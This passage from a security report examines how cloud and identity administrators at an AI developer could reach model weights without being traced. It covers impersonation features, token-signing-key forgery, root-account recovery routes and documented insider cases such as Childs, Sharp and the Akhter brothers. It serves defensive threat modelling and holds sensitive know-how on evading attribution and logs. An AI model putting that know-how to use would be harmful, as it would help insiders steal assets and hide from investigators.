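When system:admin tried to list programs while impersonating panda, Kubernetes refused because panda lacks that permission, even though system:admin belongs to the all-powerful system:masters group. The log records both names, so an investigator can see that panda did not make the request.

However, several people may share the "system:admin" account. The full entry also contains a fingerprint of the certificate the administrator signed in with, so a record of who received that certificate would identify the person. If the impersonator is a service account, the company needs the logs of the program that uses the account to find out whose request the program was handling.

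The log records the administrator's name, but any outside service that the company uses to approve requests receives only the impersonated user's details. The design document lists changing this as a non-goal. The company therefore can't use such a service to refuse requests based on who is really making them.

The original permission to impersonate is also very broad. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, someone who may act as a user can do everything that user can, in every namespace. If she may impersonate any group, she can act as a member of system:masters. Version 1.36 turned on a narrower option by default, as a beta feature. It requires separate permissions for whom she may impersonate and what she may do while impersonating. Every permitted action applies to every permitted user, so a company can't let a program read as one user and write only as another. The broad permission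 still works, so the company has to remove it from anyone it wants to restrict.

### Roles in AWS and the source identity field

On AWS, many people can share a role. When one of them uses it, the log records the role and a session name, which the person may have chosen. Investigators used to work backward from that entry to the person. The main method, Griggs writes in *Keep track of AWS user activity with SourceIdentity attribute*, was to track the access keys each time a user took on a new role.

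AWS (2021) introduced a field called source identity that April, so that investigators no longer have to piece together several entries, possibly from several accounts. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* gives sample entries and uses an employee called Diego Ramirez as an example. Put together and shortened, an entry for something Diego did would look like this:

```
type: AssumedRole
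role: DevRole
session: Dev1
sourceIdentity: DiegoRamirez
```

Without the last line, the entry shows only that someone used DevRole under the label Dev1. The second record is the earlier entry for the request to use the role. If the role is in another account, AWS logs that request in both accounts.

The source identity can't change during a session, and it carries over if Diego uses one role to get into another. A company can also set a role to refuse anyone whose source identity isn't on an approved list.

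But the company, not AWS, fills in the field, usually from an attribute in its identity provider. An identity administrator who can edit that attribute could put Diego's name on her own session, and her name would then appear only in the identity provider's record of the edit. AWS tells customers to make sure they control how the value is provided, which in practice means controlling the identity administrators.

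AWS also doesn't record the field when one of its own services acts on an employee's behalf, and people can't use the AWS website to switch to a role that requires it. For outside vendors with temporary access, AWS adds a different field that identifies the vendor's account but not the person at the vendor who used it.

If a cluster administrator at the example company reads the weights through the training jobs' service account, an investigator has to compare timestamps in the bucket's and cluster's logs to identify the administrator. This is difficult if dozens of training jobs are running.

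### Domain-wide delegation in Google Workspace

Google Workspace customers can let a program open employees' email, files and calendars without asking the employees. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* gives examples such as tools that copy a company's files from another service and programs that add events to calendars. A super administrator authorizes a service account, which can then get tokens for users. *Using domain-wide-delegation on Google Cloud without service account keys* (2022) explains that some of Google's services don't accept tokens issued to service accounts, so programs that run unattended have to get a user's token instead.

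Despite its name, domain-wide delegation is impersonation as Jones and colleagues use the term. Google Cloud warns that a service account with this power can impersonate any user in the company, including super administrators. The customer can limit the account to certain kinds of data, such as calendars, but can't limit whose data it reaches. If the limits allow administrative tasks, anyone who can use the service account has the power of a super administrator.

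Suppose the example company moved its email and documents to Google Workspace and gave a backup tool this kind of access. An engineer who maintains the tool uses its service account to download a confidential file as the head of research. Hunters' *Google Workspace domain-wide-delegation on GCP Service Account*, a guide from a security company, states that such actions appear in the logs under the targeted user's identity. In simplified form, the entry would be:

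```
user: head of research
event: download
file: results of unreleased model tests
```

The entry names neither the engineer nor the backup tool. Two other records could help:

- Google Workspace logs each authorization of domain-wide delegation. This would tell an investigator which service accounts could have posed as the head of research. Elastic's *Google Workspace API Access Granted via Domain-Wide Delegation* (2020) is a ready-made alert for this event.
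- To get a user's token, a service account has to sign a request. A log of who asked for that signature would lead to the engineer.

The second record exists only if the signing happens somewhere the company can log it. A customer can download the service account's private key and sign on any computer, or leave the key with Google and ask Google to sign, which Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* recommends. If the engineer has a copy of the key, she can sign without asking anyone. Google Cloud lists this as a threat, because someone who signs in with such a key can hide their identity behind the service account.

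### What a signing key proves

An identity provider also has a private key, which it uses to sign the tokens it issues. Other systems check the signature with a matching public key. If m is the content of a token, including its subject and expiry time, the identity provider uses its private key k to compute a signature:

s = Sign(k, m)

A system that receives the token uses the public key p to compute Verify(p, m, s), and accepts the token if the signature is valid. The result doesn't depend on who computed s. Someone with a copy of k can therefore write any subject into m and sign it. She doesn't need that user's password or second factor, and the user doesn't have to sign in.

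If she forged a token for a research engineer and read the example company's weights with it, the entry would look like this:

```
user: research engineer
event: read
file: model weights
token signature: valid
```

An ordinary visit by that engineer would produce the same entry, but the identity provider has no record of issuing the forged token. As long as only the identity provider has the signing key, every token with a valid signature is also on its list of issued tokens. Anyone else who has the key can forge a token that has a valid signature but isn't on the list. A system will accept that token unless it checks the list as well as the signature.

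The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that reviewed major cyber incidents, recommends this check to cloud providers in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It reports that Google rebuilt its identity system to use the check wherever possible, but that outside services relying on a cloud provider's tokens can't use it. An administrator who can add entries to the list could also get around the check by adding her own forged token.

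### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign and Storm-0558

The SolarWinds campaign, discovered in December 2020, made this kind of forgery widely known. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders went further into a much smaller number of networks, and in some of these they stole the signing key from the victim's own sign-in server and forged tokens for the victim's cloud services. The people who run such a server can also access that key.

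The Cyber Safety Review Board found that in 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, used a Microsoft signing key to get into the email of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Secretary of Commerce and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage. The old key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens meant it also worked for companies and governments. This gave the group access to essentially any account on the service.

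The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, 2023, a month after the first known access. It had paid for a log that recorded each time an application opened a mailbox, and its security staff had written their own alert for unusual patterns. The tokens were valid, so the staff detected the intrusion from how the group used them. Most of the other victims didn't have this log, and Microsoft couldn't supply it for the period before a victim turned it on.

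Microsoft disabled the key on June 24. Its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any new token that carried its signature had to be a forgery. This helped Microsoft trace what the group had done.

According to the Board, it is still unknown how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including one that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it. It found no evidence of a malicious insider and considered one unlikely. In September 2023, it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realized that it had never found a dump containing the key, but didn't publicly correct the statement until March 2024.

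Microsoft lacked the logs to settle the question, so the lack of evidence against an insider is only fairly weak reassurance. The Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

Token systems can fail similarly without a stolen key. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw (CVE-2025-55241) that would have let him act as a Global Administrator in almost any company's Entra tenant. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cites two severity scores for the flaw, 10 and 9 out of 10.

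Mollema, in *One Token to rule them all* (2025), traces the problem to Actor tokens, which Microsoft's services use to act for users when they contact each other. The email service Exchange, for example, gets a signed token that identifies Exchange, then wraps it in a second, unsigned token that names the user. Anyone with the signed token could name different users in the unsigned one for 24 hours, and customers' sign-in restrictions didn't apply. The flaw was that an older interface to Entra didn't check that the token came from the same tenant as the user. A token from Mollema's test tenant therefore worked in other tenants, although he tried it only in ones he was allowed to access.

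Entra made no record when it issued an Actor token, and someone who used the flaw only to read a company's directory would have left no trace there. Changes usually did appear in the audit log. Mollema shows an entry that mixes two identities:

```
initiated by (user name): a Global Administrator
initiated by (display name): Office 365 Exchange Online
```

The token contained both the actor and the subject, but the log merged them into one "user". A reader who didn't know about Actor tokens would probably have blamed the administrator. Mollema and two other researchers wrote a search for the mismatch that companies can run on their own logs. It excludes cases in which Exchange and similar services legitimately act for users.

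Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide by July 17. In August, Microsoft stopped customers from getting Actor tokens for the older interface. It found no sign of abuse in its internal data. Customers can search for suspicious changes, but they have to rely on Microsoft to know whether anyone read their directories.

Microsoft had signed the Actor token, so checking for forged signatures would not have helped. Systems that receive tokens also have to check which company a token is for and whom its holder may represent.

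### What hardware key storage prevents

A hardware security module is a device that stores a private key and signs with it on request, but doesn't release it. Someone who breaks into the sign-in server can't copy the key and use it elsewhere to forge tokens for years. The intruder has to keep sending requests to the device, and the company can log those requests and cut off the intruder's access.

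The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping keys in isolated systems, with dedicated hardware where feasible, though it accepts that such hardware may be impractical at very large scale. Microsoft's leading theory in March 2024 was that mistakes by its staff had let the key leave the secure signing environment and the group then found it in a less protected one. If that is right, a device that never released the key would have prevented the theft.

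The device can check whether a program has permission to request signatures, but not whether the person named in a token has signed in, so it will sign a false token if an approved program requests it. Google's advice on domain-wide delegation reflects the same limit. Customers who leave the key with Google still need to check who holds roles such as Service Account Token Creator, because those people can have Google sign for them.

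Suppose the example company runs its own identity provider and keeps the signing key in a hardware module. Two engineers maintain the sign-in software, and a third person decides which programs may use the module. None of them is a super-administrator of the identity provider. Either engineer could change the software so that it requests a token for a research engineer who hasn't signed in, and the third person could approve a program of her own to do the same. Each of them can therefore read the weights, unless the company splits the key so that each signature requires several people, or requires a second person to approve changes to the software and the module's settings.

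The bucket's log would list the research engineer as the user. The module's log would show a signature request from the sign-in software, which makes thousands a day, so the investigator would also need the record of who last changed that software. If the company buys its identity provider as a cloud service instead, the vendor's staff fill these roles and the vendor keeps the records.

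## Account recovery, email and domain names as routes to root

People lose passwords and security keys, so vendors offer recovery routes, which are processes for regaining control of an account without those credentials. Anyone who can pass a route's checks can take control of the account, even if they never had its credentials, so the route amounts to a second set of credentials.

The easiest route determines how well an account is protected. If a normal sign-in takes the cooperation of m₀ people, and the recovery routes take m₁, m₂ and so on, the smallest number of people who can get in is

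m = min(m₀, m₁, m₂, …)

A company that gives the root user's password to one person and the second factor to another has m₀ = 2, but m = 1 if a third person can complete a recovery alone.

### From the registrar to the root password

The example company's IT manager can redirect its email because the registrar also hosts the domain's records, including the one that determines where email is delivered. If he did, the link AWS sends to reset the root password would go to a server he chose.

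AWS relies on the same chain to help honest customers regain access. Its *Troubleshoot issues with the root user* advises a customer who has lost the root user's mailbox to restore the deleted address or set up a catch-all, which collects mail for addresses that no longer exist. Both methods work because the customer owns the domain. They do not work for member accounts whose root credentials the customer has deleted, because AWS blocks password recovery for those accounts.

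Anyone can request a reset for any address. According to CloudSLAW's *OUs, SCPs, and a Root User Account Recovery*, another lesson from Securosis, the error message shows whether an address belongs to an AWS account. The lesson recommends putting a random string in the address so that outsiders can't guess it. This doesn't stop the IT manager if he knows the address, or can collect all the domain's mail and look for messages from AWS.

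An address outside the company's domain can be worse. CloudSLAW reports finding root users tied to the personal email of a developer who left eight years earlier. AWS (2019) told companies in that situation that they had to ask the former administrator for the credentials.

Besides the IT manager, the people who run the mail system can get the reset link, because they can read the mailbox or forward its messages. So can anyone at the help desk who can reset the password and authenticator of the employee who owns the mailbox. An outsider who persuades the help desk that he is that employee gets the same access, so the security of the root password depends on how well the help desk checks callers' identities.

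### Where the second factor breaks the chain

A new password does not get the IT manager past the second factor. In *URGENT*, a post on AWS's public help forum, one company wrote that it had the root user's mailbox and had reset the password, but a former developer had the second-factor device and wasn't answering. The company's website had been down for more than ten days, and its only other usable login could only view bills.

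AWS lets a root user who has lost their second-factor device sign in another way. AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM* (MFA, multi-factor authentication, is AWS's term for a second factor) explains that the user enters the password, follows a link sent by email, then answers a call to the account's primary contact number and types in six digits from the screen. Someone who controls the mailbox can both reset the password and follow the link, so the phone number is the only remaining barrier.

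If the finance manager keeps the company phone with that number, the IT manager needs either to get her help or to change the number. AWS tells customers to sign in as an administrator of the account to update it, so people with administrator roles in the example company's management account could change it, unless a permission boundary reserves that action.

| Way in as the management account's root user | What it takes | Who can supply it |
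|---|---|---|
| Normal sign-in | Password and device | The two people who keep them |
| Password reset | Mailbox and device | The IT manager, mail staff or help desk, with whoever keeps the device |
| Password reset and lost-device procedure | Mailbox and contact phone | The IT manager, mail staff or help desk, with the finance manager or an administrator who can change the number |
| Request to AWS Support | Identity documents and a notarized statement | Someone whom AWS accepts as the account's owner |

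The arrangement in the third row is weaker than it looks, because any of the four identity administrators can replace the credentials of both the mailbox's owner and a cloud administrator who can change the phone number. A single identity administrator could therefore gain access to the root user, which no permission boundary limits, even though the company had divided the password and device between two other people.

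Carriers also reassign phone numbers. In *Locked out of root account (lost MFA + stolen phone)*, another post on the forum, a customer reported that the carrier had deactivated the number on the account and given it to someone else, who would have received AWS's call. AWS recommends using a company phone number instead of an employee's own, mainly because recovery can be difficult if the number belongs to someone who has left.

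According to AWS, a customer can ask AWS Support to disable the email-and-phone substitute. The route in the third row of the table is then unavailable, and a company with no working device has to go through Support.

### The Liquid hijacking

Attackers have used control of a company's domain to reach its internal systems. In November 2020, GoDaddy, a registrar, mistakenly gave an attacker control of a domain belonging to Liquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Krebs on Security (2020) quotes Liquid's chief executive, Mike Kayamori, as saying that this let the attacker change the domain's records and take over several internal email accounts. The attacker then got into part of Liquid's infrastructure and its document storage. SecurityWeek reported that NiceHash, another cryptocurrency service, had announced a similar breach after GoDaddy handed over control of its account.

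The Liquid breach was as much a support failure as a domain hijacking, because GoDaddy made the transfer itself. A stronger password on Liquid's GoDaddy account would probably not have prevented it. Published reports don't mention the attacker becoming a root user, but they show that control of the domain was enough to use email to get into systems unrelated to the website.

Attackers still target registrars. CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated* covers a wave of hijackings in which affected sites' operators reported compromises at the registrar level. Registrars also have their own cloud accounts. easyDNS (2026), which sells domain services, disclosed that it had discovered an unauthorized login to its AWS account on November 26, and that the incident exposed some customer data. A company's list of people who could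 reach its root user may therefore need to include its registrar's administrators.

### What vendors accept as proof

Google relies heavily on domain ownership. An administrator who has forgotten their password and has no recovery phone or email can add a Google-supplied record to the domain's settings. If Google finds the record, it may let the administrator set a new password immediately. Otherwise, support staff can take over and may ask for more evidence.

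An ordinary employee can become a super administrator by proving ownership of the domain. The employee needs an active account and has to add a similar record to the domain. Google then contacts the existing administrators and promotes the employee if those administrators are inactive and don't respond. Google's instructions don't specify how long it waits. If the example company used Google Workspace, the IT manager could make this request, but any current super administrator could stop it by answering. The check fails only if nobody reads Google's messages, which could well happen because Google advises people to use these accounts rarely. Google suggests sending such notices to a second address that the administrator checks every day.

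Google also asks about the account's history. Its *Security best practices for administrator accounts* lists the date the account was created, the number of users, an order number, the billing address, and the type and last four digits of the credit card. Finance staff would know several of these, and a person doesn't need to get every answer right. Google requires proof of domain ownership as well, so an accountant who knew all the answers would still need the registrar login.

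At some vendors, billing contacts have a more direct role. Atlassian's *New Team Member Needs Admin Access After Site and Org Admin Leaves* covers a company whose only administrator has left. Someone listed as a billing or technical contact can open the support request. This gives a person with no administrative permissions a recognized way to ask for access, though it doesn't guarantee they will get it.

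AWS's *Required Documentation for MFA Removal & Email Change* (2025) calls for government photo identification and a notarized affidavit. Proof of address, such as a utility bill, lease or bank statement, is optional for removing a second factor but mandatory for changing the root user's email address. The address must match one on the account.

The customer with the stolen phone went through this process, which took several days in all. AWS accepted an affidavit from a local notary outside the United States and copies of the customer's identification, waited 24 hours, and removed the second factor. The customer then signed in as root with the email address and password.

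### Corporate authority as a route without a password

A vendor has to decide who can act for a company, because a company can't appear before a notary itself. The vendor may ultimately restore an account to whoever proves they have that authority. If so, a chief executive or board member could gain root access without a password, a device or any role in the cloud.

Microsoft's procedures support this most clearly. A company locked out of its Entra tenant can open a support request, and Microsoft says its Data Protection Team can reset an administrator's credentials or help the company "claim ownership of normal tenants". According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, the company should expect to provide official business documents, because control of the domain is not enough by itself. Under that rule, the IT manager couldn't take over the tenant with only the registrar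 login, but an officer with the right documents would have a reasonable case.

The evidence from AWS is mixed. The documents on its list show a person's identity and address, not their position in a company, and AWS rejects employee ID cards. The company whose developer had disappeared sent AWS bank statements and an authorization on its letterhead. An expert on the forum replied that, without the contact phone, the only option was for AWS Support to "validate your title to the account". The thread doesn't record whether AWS accepted the papers.

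In 2019, AWS stated that its support staff can't change a root user's credentials "for any reason". But the 2025 list covers requests to remove the second factor and to change the root user's email address, and whoever receives mail at the new address can reset the password without help from Support.

Google asks anyone recovering the account to show control of the domain, which an officer may not have. But an officer who can prove authority over the company could probably ask the registrar to return the domain, then use it to recover the account.

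These vendors restore accounts to people without working credentials, on evidence they assess case by case, though none promises to give an account to an officer who asks for it. An AI developer should therefore assume that its officers, acting openly and with time, could regain control of its cloud organization even if no employee had the root credentials. This route is poorly suited to secret theft, because it leaves a signed request with the vendor and may alert the current administrators. An executive who wanted the weights quietly would do better to pressure an employee who already has access. The route matters more in an open dispute, for example if a board dismisses a chief executive whom the administrators support. The vendor might then receive two claims to the same account and have to choose between them or wait for a court to rule.

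### Safeguards and the danger of lockout

Some registries, the organizations that run top-level domains such as .com, offer a registry lock. The registry then refuses to transfer a domain or change which servers hold its records until it has confirmed the request with named people through a separate channel. A lock could block a transfer like the one GoDaddy made, but it does not cover the records themselves. At the example company, the registrar hosts the records, so the IT manager could still redirect the mail. To prevent that, the company would have to move the records to another provider and give that login to someone else.

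A domain lock also depends on the security of the registry that runs the top-level domain. *Google Domains Impacted by Recent ccTLD Hijacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers took control of .gh, .sl and .as, the top-level domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and obtained website certificates for several Google domains. Whoever controls a top-level domain can redirect the names under it, so the choice of top-level domain matters for a domain that receives the root account's email.

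A company can keep its main domain and mail system out of root account recovery by using a separate domain only for root users' email addresses. This domain has a different registrar and a different custodian, and its mailbox doesn't depend on the identity provider, so one identity administrator can't reach root alone through email recovery. Someone has to keep renewing the domain, because a stranger who registered it after it lapsed would receive the reset links.

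The separation also prevents a circular lockout. *Locked out of AWS root account* describes a customer who moved a domain's records into AWS but forgot to add the mail records. AWS was sending sign-in codes to an address at that domain, so the customer couldn't receive the code needed to get in and fix the records.

Dividing the factors among several people protects against a dishonest custodian but makes lockout more likely. AWS advises that recovery should not depend on any specific individual. A developer can achieve both aims by giving each factor more than one custodian and giving nobody more than one factor. If e people can read the mailbox and f others can supply the second factor, signing in as root takes one person from each group, and e × f pairs can do it. With two people in each group, there are four such pairs, and one person in each group can be away.

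Spare devices help with f. AWS allows up to eight for a root user, and any one of them is enough for the second factor. If eight people each hold a device, any of them can provide that factor without the others' agreement. The company would do better to keep two or three devices in separate safes.

Losing access to the root user is less serious in a member account than in the management account. If the company manages root access centrally and a member account has no root credentials, AWS tells that account's users to ask their administrator for help with any task that requires root. The management account has no account above it, so if the example company disabled the phone substitute and then lost every device, it would have to persuade AWS to let it back in as root, though its other administrators could carry on with most of their work.

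## Recorded cases of administrators misusing their power

Courts and government auditors have documented several cases of administrators using their access against the organizations that granted it. Most of the administrators were technicians acting on their own. In a disputed case at the US National Labor Relations Board, a whistleblower alleges that the order to hand over top-level access came from superiors.

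### Lockout and deletion

Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, built a fiber-optic network that served more than 65 city departments by 2008. According to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), he at first shared the administrator password with his assistant, but from the spring of 2007 only he had it.

Childs also blocked the usual ways of recovering access. Network devices normally keep their settings in memory that survives a power cut, and someone at the device can use a recovery feature to set a new password. Childs stored the core routers' settings only in memory that empties when the power goes off, so a recovery attempt would have erased them. He turned off the recovery feature on the departments' own devices and installed modems that let him enter the network without leaving a record.

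In May 2007, a department had trouble reaching a database while Childs was away, and his manager learned that nobody else had access. The manager didn't confront him, fearing that he would work less. In February 2008, Childs refused a direct instruction to share the password. When the city reassigned him on July 9, he gave officials false passwords. He withheld the real ones until July 21, when he gave them to the mayor. No service failed in those twelve days, but nobody could maintain the network. The city postponed a power shutdown at its data center because the routers might have lost their settings.

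Childs argued that he was protecting the network from unqualified managers and that the matter was an employment dispute. A jury convicted him of denying computer services to an authorized user. The trial court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,485,791 in restitution, and the appeal court upheld both. The trial court had dismissed three charges about the modems, so the conviction wasn't based on secret access.

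Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. The company fired them in an online meeting on February 18, 2025, after it discovered Sohaib's conviction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*, the brothers then deleted about 96 government databases.

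The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a more detailed account, though its claims are allegations. The company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m. but left Muneeb's working. At 4:56 Muneeb blocked other users from a database and deleted it, and within an hour he had deleted the rest. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the database servers' logs. The brothers deleted event logs, and an accomplice later wiped their company laptops, but prosecutors could still reconstruct much of the evening to the minute.

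On May 7, 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faced up to 21 years in prison, with sentencing set for September 9. The password charge arose because, while still employed, he looked up a password at his brother's request. It belonged to a person who had filed a discrimination complaint, and someone later used it to open that person's email. Disabling both accounts before the meeting would probably have saved the databases, but by then he had already looked up the password.

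### Copying data and hiding who did it

Edward Snowden was a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to Packet Storm, he copied 1.5 million files between August 2012 and May 2013. Sophos, a security company, reports that he used the access that came with his job and also tricked colleagues into sharing their credentials. Both accounts come from the technology press, not from a court's findings. If Sophos is right, any log of what he did with those credentials would have shown his colleagues' names. The copying became public because he gave documents to journalists. US prosecutors charged him in 2013, after he had left the country.

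Official records give more detail about what the NSA did next. VOA reported that the agency was taking 41 technical measures, including two-person control of every place where someone could access data. The DOD Office of Inspector General (2016), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, later audited the measures on privileged access. Sophos (2017) lists seven of these, including a two-person rule that covers data centers and machine rooms. A second person at a machine room can't review the commands that an administrator types from a desk elsewhere.

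FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA had fully or partly carried out four of the seven measures and had reduced the number of system administrators. But system administrators are only some of the people with privileged access. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes a *New York Times* account of the audit, which found that the agency had failed to meaningfully reduce the number of privileged users or to fully install software that monitored them. The NSA could hardly measure a reduction, because it didn't know how many privileged users it had before the leaks. It told the auditors it had lost the spreadsheet it used to track them, according to the Washington Free Beacon.

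Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer and cloud administrator at Ubiquiti, a networking equipment maker, and had credentials for its AWS accounts. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he downloaded gigabytes of confidential data. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, states that he changed how long the company kept its logs and altered the names of his sessions to make coworkers appear responsible. Prosecutors refer to "session file names" and don't specify whether these were the session names AWS users can choose when they take on a role.

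Ubiquiti put Sharp on the team that responded to the theft. While on the team, he anonymously demanded 50 bitcoin from the company, then worth about $1.9 million. The company refused, and he published some of the files. He had used a commercial privacy service to hide his internet address, but a brief internet outage at his home exposed it during the download, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. When FBI agents searched his house in March 2021, they also had records showing he had bought the service months before the theft.

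Sharp then posed as a whistleblower and told reporters that an outsider had gained root access to the company's AWS accounts. The share price fell about 20 percent. He pleaded guilty in February 2023 to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. The judge rejected his claim that the theft began as an "unsanctioned security drill", according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023). She sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

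### The Labor Relations Board allegations

The National Labor Relations Board enforces US law on unions and unfair labor practices. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an engineer who worked on its cloud systems, gave Congress a sworn declaration about staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut costs and modernize federal technology. The declaration is part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

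Berulis alleges that on March 3, 2025, an assistant chief information officer relayed instructions by phone to give DOGE staff "tenant owner" accounts, with more power than the agency's own chief information officer had, and to keep no record of creating them. The agency had limited roles designed for auditors, but he says that using those instead was not open to discussion. The accounts he describes resemble the Owner role at the top of Azure's hierarchy, which a Global Administrator can reach by elevating their access. Berulis himself could become a Global Administrator for at most an hour at a time, with a stated reason and someone's approval, whereas the alleged accounts would have had Owner-like power permanently and without approval.

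Over the next few weeks, Berulis writes, he found gaps in the logs, monitoring tools switched off and about 10 gigabytes of unexplained outgoing data. Someone at a Russian internet address tried to sign in to new accounts with what appeared to be the correct passwords, but a rule against foreign sign-ins blocked the attempts. In early April, he says, instructions came to drop a planned report to US-CERT, the federal team that responds to security incidents.

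Berulis heard the central instruction secondhand. He concedes that he couldn't tell which accounts DOGE used or prove what data left the agency. He describes the agency's tools for detecting insider threats as immature at the time, so some of the missing evidence may never have existed. Krebs (2025) partly supports his account, finding that a program Berulis says the new accounts downloaded closely resembles one that a DOGE employee had published that January.

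An agency spokesperson denied that DOGE had asked for or received access and said an internal investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) quoted a White House spokesperson who called DOGE's team "extremely public and transparent". WUFT reported in May 2025 that the agency's inspector general had opened an investigation.

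Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later found no sign-ins to the accounts of two DOGE staff during their formal assignment to the agency, from April 16 to July 25, 2025 (*Department of Government Efficiency*, 2026). GAO left out March to avoid overlapping with the inspector general, so its finding neither supports nor contradicts Berulis's allegations about that month.

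The agency had deleted the pair's accounts on individual systems before GAO asked to see them, so GAO couldn't verify how much access those accounts had. GAO did check the sign-in logs of the main accounts that the two would have needed to reach the other systems. *Wired*, excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), therefore goes too far in concluding that GAO had no way to confirm what agency staff told it.

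The inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026, according to *Wired*. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) contains no finding about DOGE. Its list of recommendations that the agency had not yet carried out includes two from August 2025, to review all privileged accounts every year and to log events to the federal standard.

### Comparing the cases

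| Case | Did the person act alone? | Did logs name them? | Did leadership order the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childs | Yes | Not when he used the modems | No, he defied his managers |
| Snowden | Yes, reportedly with colleagues' credentials | Reportedly not when he used those credentials | No |
| Sharp | Yes | He altered session names to implicate coworkers | No |
| Akhter brothers | No, the jury found a conspiracy | Prosecutors attribute the deletions to Muneeb | No |
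| Labor Relations Board | Allegedly several people | Allegedly no usable records | Allegedly, but the agency denies giving access |

Requiring a second person's approval might have stopped Sharp's downloads, since nobody seems to have helped him. It would have been less reliable against the Akhters, who worked for the same company and might have been able to approve each other's requests.

Logs helped least where the administrator could edit or bypass them. Sharp could change the log retention settings, but he couldn't change the records of the company that sold him his privacy service, and those records helped to contradict him. None of these people needed to forge a token, as the intruders in the SolarWinds campaign did, because their jobs already gave them enough access.

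### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Childs, Snowden, Sharp and the Akhters all did something their employers were bound to notice. Childs refused to hand over passwords, the Akhters deleted databases that agencies were using, Snowden went to the press, and Sharp sent a ransom note. An administrator who copied the same files as Sharp but demanded no ransom might never have been caught.

The four known cases don't show how many incidents there have been, because nothing in them indicates what fraction of incidents come to light. There could have been eight incidents if half come to light, or 400 if only one in a hundred does. The better administrators are at concealing misuse, the smaller that fraction is. Calculating a rate would also require the number of administrators who had the opportunity, which nobody has counted.

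Published cases are a skewed sample even of the incidents that employers discover, because an employer can dismiss someone quietly and prosecutors choose which cases to bring. An AI developer therefore can't take a short list of convictions as evidence that its own administrators are safe, though hidden misuse isn't necessarily common. The cases are more useful as proof that a cloud administrator can steal data and then join the investigation, and that a manager can know for about nine months that only one engineer can administer a network before telling him to share the password.

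### When leadership orders the access

Most of the controls described so far check whether a person follows the organization's rules. They work poorly against leaders, who can change the rules or tell the staff who enforce them to make an exception. In January 2025 an executive order required federal agency heads to take "all necessary steps" to give DOGE full and prompt access to unclassified records and systems. Under such an order, a request for broad access can comply with policy even if security staff consider it dangerous.

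Whether or not investigators confirm Berulis's account, it identifies safeguards that depend on an organization's leaders. His agency had time limits, approvals, limited roles for auditors and a procedure for reporting incidents to an outside team. He alleges that instructions from superiors overrode all of these, without anyone having to defeat a technical control.

A technician who receives such an order can refuse, but refusing can lead to a criminal conviction, as it did for Childs. He considered his managers unfit to have the passwords, and the appeal court rejected his argument that the law he broke was meant only for outside hackers. He had also lied, disabled recovery and kept the only copies of the settings, so the ruling doesn't make every refusal a crime. An engineer who declines to create an account for an executive is in a much better position than one who locks the executives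 out.

Safeguards against leaders must depend on something the leaders don't control, such as storage that nobody can erase before a set date, or an overseer outside the chain of command. Even an independent overseer may rely on those leaders for money. In December 2025 the Labor Relations Board accepted a $600,000 cut to its inspector general's budget, against a request of $2.3 million. The inspector general objected that her office could not maintain sufficient oversight without the requested funds, although her report records no attempt to use the budget to interfere with the office's independence.

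At the example company, the chief executive could phone one of the four identity administrators and ask her to add an adviser to the research engineers' group, which would let the adviser read the model weights. The identity provider would log the administrator's name and the adviser's, but if the chief executive made the request only by phone, the company's systems would have no record of who gave the order. Any alert would go to a security team that ultimately reports to the chief executive. Some AI developers exclude certain insiders from the threats their security is meant to withstand, so their plans may not cover this case.

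## Logs that administrators cannot silently alter

An administrator who wants to hide an action can stop a system from recording it, change the record, destroy it, or count on nobody reading it. A log that resists all of these has four properties:

- The system records every event that matters.
- Entries stay as the system wrote them.
- Entries stay available for as long as someone might need them.
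- Someone independent of the administrator reads them.

Cryptography can reveal that someone changed an entry, and write-once storage can keep entries from disappearing. Neither can show that the system logged an action at all, or that an intact entry names the right person. Nickolas Sharp attacked the availability of Ubiquiti's logs without editing any entries, by changing how long the company kept them.

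### Hash chains

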